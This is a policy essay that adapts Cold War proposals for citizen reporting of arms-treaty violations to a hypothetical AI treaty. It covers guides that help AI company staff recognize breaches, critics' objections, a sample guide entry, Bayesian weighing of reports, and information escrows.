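*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea to a 1946 essay by the scientist and activist Leo Szilard. Lewis Bohn developed it in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organization. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) reports that Bohn wanted every government in an arms agreement to make it a crime to break the agreement or to hide a breach from the inspectors. Governments would also have to publicize these laws, and failing to do so would be a major violation. Citizens would then know the rule and their duty to report, but Bohn's proposal wouldn't have taught them what a breach looks like.

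In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) proposed that inspectors publicly announce the signs of a violation, including the use of certain machines, parts made to the tolerances of a missile gyroscope, disguised laboratories, and certain kinds of accidents. Under his plan, which he called "inspection by the people", citizens would have an explicit duty to report violations. He estimated that making 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work, so a secret program would need many people, and a single defector could expose it. But he also noted that Americans in many industries worked on projects without knowing what the product was for.

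Melman's gyroscope sign is a good model for an AI guide because a machinist can check for it by measuring a part at her own bench, even if she doesn't know the missile exists.

Under Melman's plan, the agreement would also reserve some broadcasting time and newspaper space for the inspectors to address the public, and citizens would send them reports by post. The inspectors would constantly mail themselves test letters from around the country to check whether anyone was opening or stopping the mail.

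For Melman's book, the sociologist William Evan had pollsters ask people in six countries whether they would report secret weapons work to an international inspection office. The share who said they would ranged from 50 percent in Britain to 83 percent in Japan. Scientists and engineers were more willing than everyone else, at 84 percent compared with 69 percent, though the survey included only 51 of them. But the question began "If you, yourself, knew", so the survey measured willingness to report without testing whether people would recognize such work.

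Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, revived the idea after the Cold War under the name "societal verification". He wanted the treaty and national law to make reporting both a right and a civic duty, so that telling an international body about a hidden weapons program would no longer be treason. Television and newspaper advertisements would remind people of the duty, and people would also get detailed information on how to contact the UN authority.

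Rotblat expected more from scientists, who would set up watchdog organizations and keep a register of specialists. A physicist who suddenly changed jobs or stopped publishing might have joined a secret project. Other signs were large purchases of certain equipment and the recruitment of more young scientists than a project's declared purpose would justify. Colleagues outside the secret project could see these signs, which is useful if everyone inside it is loyal. But Rotblat assumed that the treaty would also end secret weapons research. AI companies would presumably keep their trade secrets under an AI treaty, so a researcher who stopped publishing might have taken a job at one.

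Governments have shown little interest in a duty to report. Al-Sayed and colleagues describe a proposal to put a "Rotblat clause" into the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The negotiators didn't accept the proposal.

### What the critics said

Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, supported inspection by the people but thought its advocates had taken too much for granted. He argued that it would work only if people were willing to report violations, had a safe way to do so, and could recognize a violation, and if the authority could check their reports. Advocates had argued that even a simple rocket like the V-2 had more than 80,000 parts, so a government couldn't keep every potential informer out of the factories. Portnoy asked how many of those workers would know they were contributing to a violation. He thought some public education would always be necessary, for example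 through advertisements in technical journals.

Portnoy doubted that a legal duty to report would help much. If a government's laws require citizens to report but its officials tell them to keep quiet, most people will probably do nothing. He also noted that some people in Evan's poll may not have realized that the "someone" making forbidden weapons could be their own government.

Portnoy suggested giving each government a veto over what the authority told its citizens, to make the plan acceptable. A veto would be risky for a guide to signs, because a cheating government could remove the sign its own staff were most likely to notice. The verifier could respond by publishing the number of vetoes, and it would at least have learned from them where to look. Governments may also accept such a plan without meaning it. When a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960 whether he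 would turn his whole population into an inspection force, he said he was ready to sign "at any time". Thirteen years later, his successors founded Biopreparat, which secretly developed biological weapons.

More recent critics question whether the public should be involved at all. Bryan Lee, a nonproliferation researcher, points out in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* that people who report through social media aren't anonymous and that states control the gateways to the internet. He also expects misinformation and more data than anyone can handle. He would replace inspection by the people with help from "select people", meaning experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) goes further and rules out asking citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". It relies on information people already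 share and on outside experts who can interpret it.

Al-Sayed and colleagues worry about who analyzes satellite images and other public sources. Most of the money and skill for this work is in the United States and Western Europe, so analysts tend to look at countries that American leaders already distrust, and they may treat secrecy as evidence of guilt. A guide to the signs of an AI treaty breach could easily have the same bias if American engineers wrote it, since they might find secrecy normal at their own company but suspicious at a Chinese one. One remedy would be for American and Chinese engineers to write each entry together and test it on their own employers first.

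A guide for AI insiders would avoid some of these problems, because the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies are more like Lee's select people than a whole population.

### What a guide could add

A guide would help staff most with recognizing a breach. The engineer on the third of the six training jobs had no reason to ask about the other five, because nobody had told her that the history of the version she started from mattered. She wouldn't find that history in a guide, but she could learn from one that she should ask for it.

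A published guide might also deter cheating, since a leader planning a breach would have to assume that more staff could recognize it. But Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argues that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Suppose a breach is worth $10 billion to a company and would cost it $20 billion if the verifier found out. Cheating then pays as long as the chance of detection is below 50 percent, so a guide that doubled the chance from 15 to 30 percent would still not deter the company.

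Publicity could also discourage a breach, according to Portnoy. A government that has told its people why a treaty is good for them will find it harder to get their help in breaking it, and its officials may become confused about what the real policy is. An AI company would have the same difficulty if it taught its engineers the guide and soon afterwards asked them to keep a job out of the logs.

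The third benefit is legal. Where a whistleblower law requires a reasonable belief, a technician who reported a sign listed in the verifier's guide could cite the guide in court as evidence that her belief was reasonable. A company could argue that her belief was unreasonable if the guide didn't list the sign she reported, so the guide should state clearly that its list is incomplete.

### Four objections

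The most obvious danger is that violators would read the guide too. Melman describes an arms workshop in the middle of a leather tannery, which smelled so bad that inspectors wouldn't think of going in. Its operators had evidently considered how inspectors would behave. If an AI company read that a job missing from the logs was a sign of a breach, it could record the job under a false name.

A cheat could use a published guide to disguise a job under a false name, but someone would have to invent the name, keep it consistent with the bills and the chip-hours, and tell the engineer to use it. Melman observed that complex weapons need many different components, so a cheat has to hide all of them, while inspectors need to find only a few. Verifiers could also favor signs that are hard to hide, such as power use. A company able to train an advanced model also employs people who could work out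 most of the signs themselves, so keeping the guide secret would mainly keep it from junior staff.

A guide could also produce too many weak reports. Portnoy feared that honest mistakes and deliberate hoaxes would overwhelm the authority, and that ambiguous reports would cause repeated international crises. He took some comfort from the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government to comment, and only about 18 cases went on to the next stage. This shows that a small body can sort complaints without causing a crisis each time, but the Commission was receiving only about 270 a year, while American banks file about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day.

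Portnoy proposed a similar procedure for arms control. A rival power would compare each report with its own intelligence, then ask the accused government to explain any that still looked serious. Sanctions would follow only if the explanation failed and the government didn't correct the violation. For AI, it would be safer for a neutral verifier to make the first comparison, because a raw report about an American training run could reveal trade secrets to China. Rotblat suggested ignoring anonymous reports, but that would exclude the people with the most to fear. A guide can reduce the number of weak reports by listing innocent explanations beside each sign and marking which signs aren't worth reporting on their own.

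Signs also go out of date. Melman warned that an inspection system designed around present weapons might be unsuitable within a few years, and he wanted inspectors to revise their methods constantly. By 1971, Portnoy's main worry was a missile that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Melman's signs of secret missile production probably wouldn't have helped inspectors much in detecting this kind of breach, because the missile might be permitted and only the number of warheads forbidden.

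AI changes faster. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a job that needs 10^23 FLOP today would need only about 10^22 in two years. Staff who relied on a sign based on cluster size would then miss the job, and might take the small cluster as reassurance, so each entry in the guide should have an expiry date. Signs of concealment last longer than signs of a particular technique. An order to memorize false answers for inspectors would be suspicious in a data center now, just as it would have been at a Soviet institute in 1988.

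The last objection is that a guide would reveal secrets. A book on verification from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that verification needs a high level of secrecy because it is so closely connected with gathering military intelligence. If the verifier published everything it looked for, a cheat could work out what the verifier's sensors and informants couldn't see.

Melman's book dealt with this by using only public information. Its contributors had no access to classified designs, but they could work out from published literature that missile gyroscopes need extraordinary precision and that few factories could make the machines to produce them. An AI guide could follow the same rule, and a rival would then learn little from it that wasn't already public. The rule works less well for bans on research. To help staff recognize a forbidden training method, the guide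 might have to describe it, which could help someone who wanted to use it.

### A sample entry

The following example entry is for an imaginary agreement that limits the total further training each older model may receive. No verifier has published anything like it.

| Part of the entry | Text for a training engineer |
|---|---|
| The sign | Your job continues the training of an older model, and the record of that model's earlier training is missing or closed to you |
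| Innocent explanations | The company restricts the record for security; someone lost it when converting the file; the model came from another company that never published the figure |
| The question that separates them | "How much further training has this version had, and where is that recorded?" An honest team should be able to give you a total, or name someone who can, without revealing how it trained the model |
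| Strength | Weak alone. Stronger if nobody will give a total, if your own job is missing from the cluster log, or if someone removed the record after the agreement took effect |
| What to do | Write down the date, the job's name, the number of chips and the running time, if your employer allows you to keep such notes. Don't search other people's files. You may ask the verifier's helpline about the rule without naming your employer |
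| Expiry | Six months after publication, unless the verifier renews it |

The engineer could use this entry without knowing about the other five jobs or accusing anyone. The question is also safer to ask because a careful engineer might ask it anyway, though it would be less safe in a company that forbids asking about another team's work.

The verifier might need to rate the strength of the same sign differently at different companies. A missing training record is odd at a company where every engineer can read all of them, but honest teams would produce this sign all the time at a company that restricts each person to her own project, as OpenAI reportedly does.

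### How much to publish

A verifier could divide public and secret information in at least four ways.

| Design | Whom it helps most | What a cheat learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only the terms | People who have the facts but not the rule, such as the finance officer | Nothing beyond the agreement | An engineer who knows one job may not see how the terms apply to it |
| Publish signs for each role | Engineers, operators, suppliers and contractors | Which signs to hide | Cheats will hide the cheap ones |
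| Give the signs to staff in confidence | Whoever the employer puts on the list | Probably the same signs, since managers are staff too | Contractors and former employees miss out |
| Publish the terms and keep detection methods secret | People who lack only the rule, as well as the verifier's own analysts | Little about how the verifier works | Staff get no help in noticing a breach |

Publishing the terms is the easiest choice, and there is almost no good argument against it. The terms should include worked examples, such as whether six jobs on one model count as a single run. This would have been enough for the finance officer to recognize the breach.

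A confidential guide would have to go to thousands of people, some of whom would work closely with whoever had decided to cheat. It would lose most of its secrecy and still not reach the electricians and image labelers. An employee might also hesitate to show a confidential document to her lawyer, which would weaken its value as evidence that her belief was reasonable. Confidential briefings make more sense for a narrow group, such as researchers who need to know which training methods are forbidden. The verifier could hold these briefings in the same secure building where staff check their employer's declaration.

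The verifier should probably publish the terms and a list of signs for each role, but keep secret what it does with the reports. An engineer would learn from the public guide that a missing training history is weak evidence by itself. The verifier wouldn't disclose how many such reports lead to an inspection, which satellite images or power records it compares them with, or which companies it already suspects. Nuclear inspectors already divide information roughly this way.

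Even rough ratings of how serious each sign is would help a cheater a little if the guide were public, by showing which signs attract the least attention. But without the ratings, staff would have to treat every sign as equally serious, and they would file more weak reports.

None of the four designs tells staff what their employer declared, so the cluster operator would still need a declaration check.

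### One report, two reports and a rumor

Bruno Boley, who wrote the chapter on missile airframes in Melman's book, thought it unrealistic to look for one sign that would prove secret production. He expected proof to come from "the weight of accumulated discoveries".

Suppose 2 percent of AI projects are breaking the agreement. An engineer has a 60 percent chance of seeing and reporting a certain sign if their project is breaking it and a 5 percent chance if it isn't, so a report is 12 times as likely if there is a breach. In 1,000 projects with one engineer each, the verifier would receive 12 reports from the 20 projects breaking the agreement and 49 from the other 980, so only about 20 percent of the reports would come from projects with a breach.

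Now suppose each project has two engineers who notice and report the sign independently of each other. Two reports about the same project multiply the odds twice:

odds of a breach = 2/98 × 12 × 12 ≈ 2.9, or a chance of about 75 percent

Both engineers would report about 7 of the 20 cheating projects and only 2 or 3 of the honest ones. Two reports would therefore justify a serious inquiry, though a quarter of the projects reported twice would be honest. A verifier that always waited for two reports would miss 13 of the 20 breaches.

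If the verifier asks a second engineer in the same position and she hasn't seen the sign, the chance of a breach falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent. The verifier should therefore also record which people said they hadn't seen it.

The 75 percent depends on the two engineers having noticed the sign separately. They might instead have both reported a rumor, heard from the same colleague, that someone had deleted a model's training history. Once the second engineer had heard the rumor, she was about as likely to pass it on whether it was true or false, so her report leaves the chance of a breach at about 20 percent. Ten reports of the same rumor would leave it there too, but a verifier that multiplied the odds by 12 each time would be almost certain of a breach.

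In an intermediate case, the second engineer heard the rumor but then checked a record on her own screen. Her report might then be three times as likely if there was a breach as if there wasn't. That would raise the chance of a breach from 20 percent to about 42 percent.

The reporting form should ask what the person saw herself, what she heard from someone else, and when. An ambiguous entry in the guide could lead engineers who have never met to make the same mistake, so the verifier could test each entry on staff at companies it has already inspected thoroughly and rewrite any entry that produces false alarms.

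### Holding reports until they match

The engineer on job three might be reluctant to send a weak report, particularly if she will be the only person to do so. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic have proposed information escrows to address this reluctance. An escrow is a neutral third party that holds a person's report and passes it on only when a matching report arrives. Someone who has been harassed at work, for example, could deposit a complaint that stays sealed unless a second person names the same harasser, so neither has to come forward first.

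Harassment complaints are easy to match because each one names a person. The six engineers' deposits might not share a name, since the company could have given each team a different code name for the model. The deposits would need other facts that connect the jobs, such as the cluster, the dates and the file each job started from. If every job continues from the previous one, each engineer could deposit a hash of the file she received and another of the file she produced. The output hash from job two would match the input hash from job three, so the escrow could link the two jobs. A company could break the chain by changing a single number in the file between jobs, but it would need someone to do this each time.

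An escrow for an AI agreement could also open when the estimates deposited in it add up to a set limit. If each of the six engineers deposited an estimate of her own job's FLOP, the third deposit would take the total over the ban threshold. The escrow would then send all three estimates to the verifier, even though none of the engineers had suspected a breach. Overlap between reports would be less of a problem than with a rumor, because each engineer would be reporting firsthand on a different job.

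This would work only if people who suspect nothing make deposits. Few would bother unless doing so was routine, so the agreement might have to require a short entry from the engineer on every job above a certain size. The staff would in effect keep a second log, which the company couldn't edit.

The escrow would need protection from the company as well. A manager could deposit a false report about his own project to see whether it matched another, which would tell him that somebody had talked. To prevent this, the escrow should notify only the verifier when it finds a match. It should also check that two deposits come from two different people, which means someone would have to hold the names, and a court or a spy might get them.

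Waiting for a match can be dangerous when time is short, and the six jobs take only about 17 days. A person who has seen a manager order false entries in the log shouldn't have to wait for a second witness, so the deposit form could offer a choice between holding the report for a match and sending it immediately. The law would also need to protect a sealed deposit as if it were a report, since an employer might otherwise argue that an employee whose deposit was never opened hadn't reported anything.
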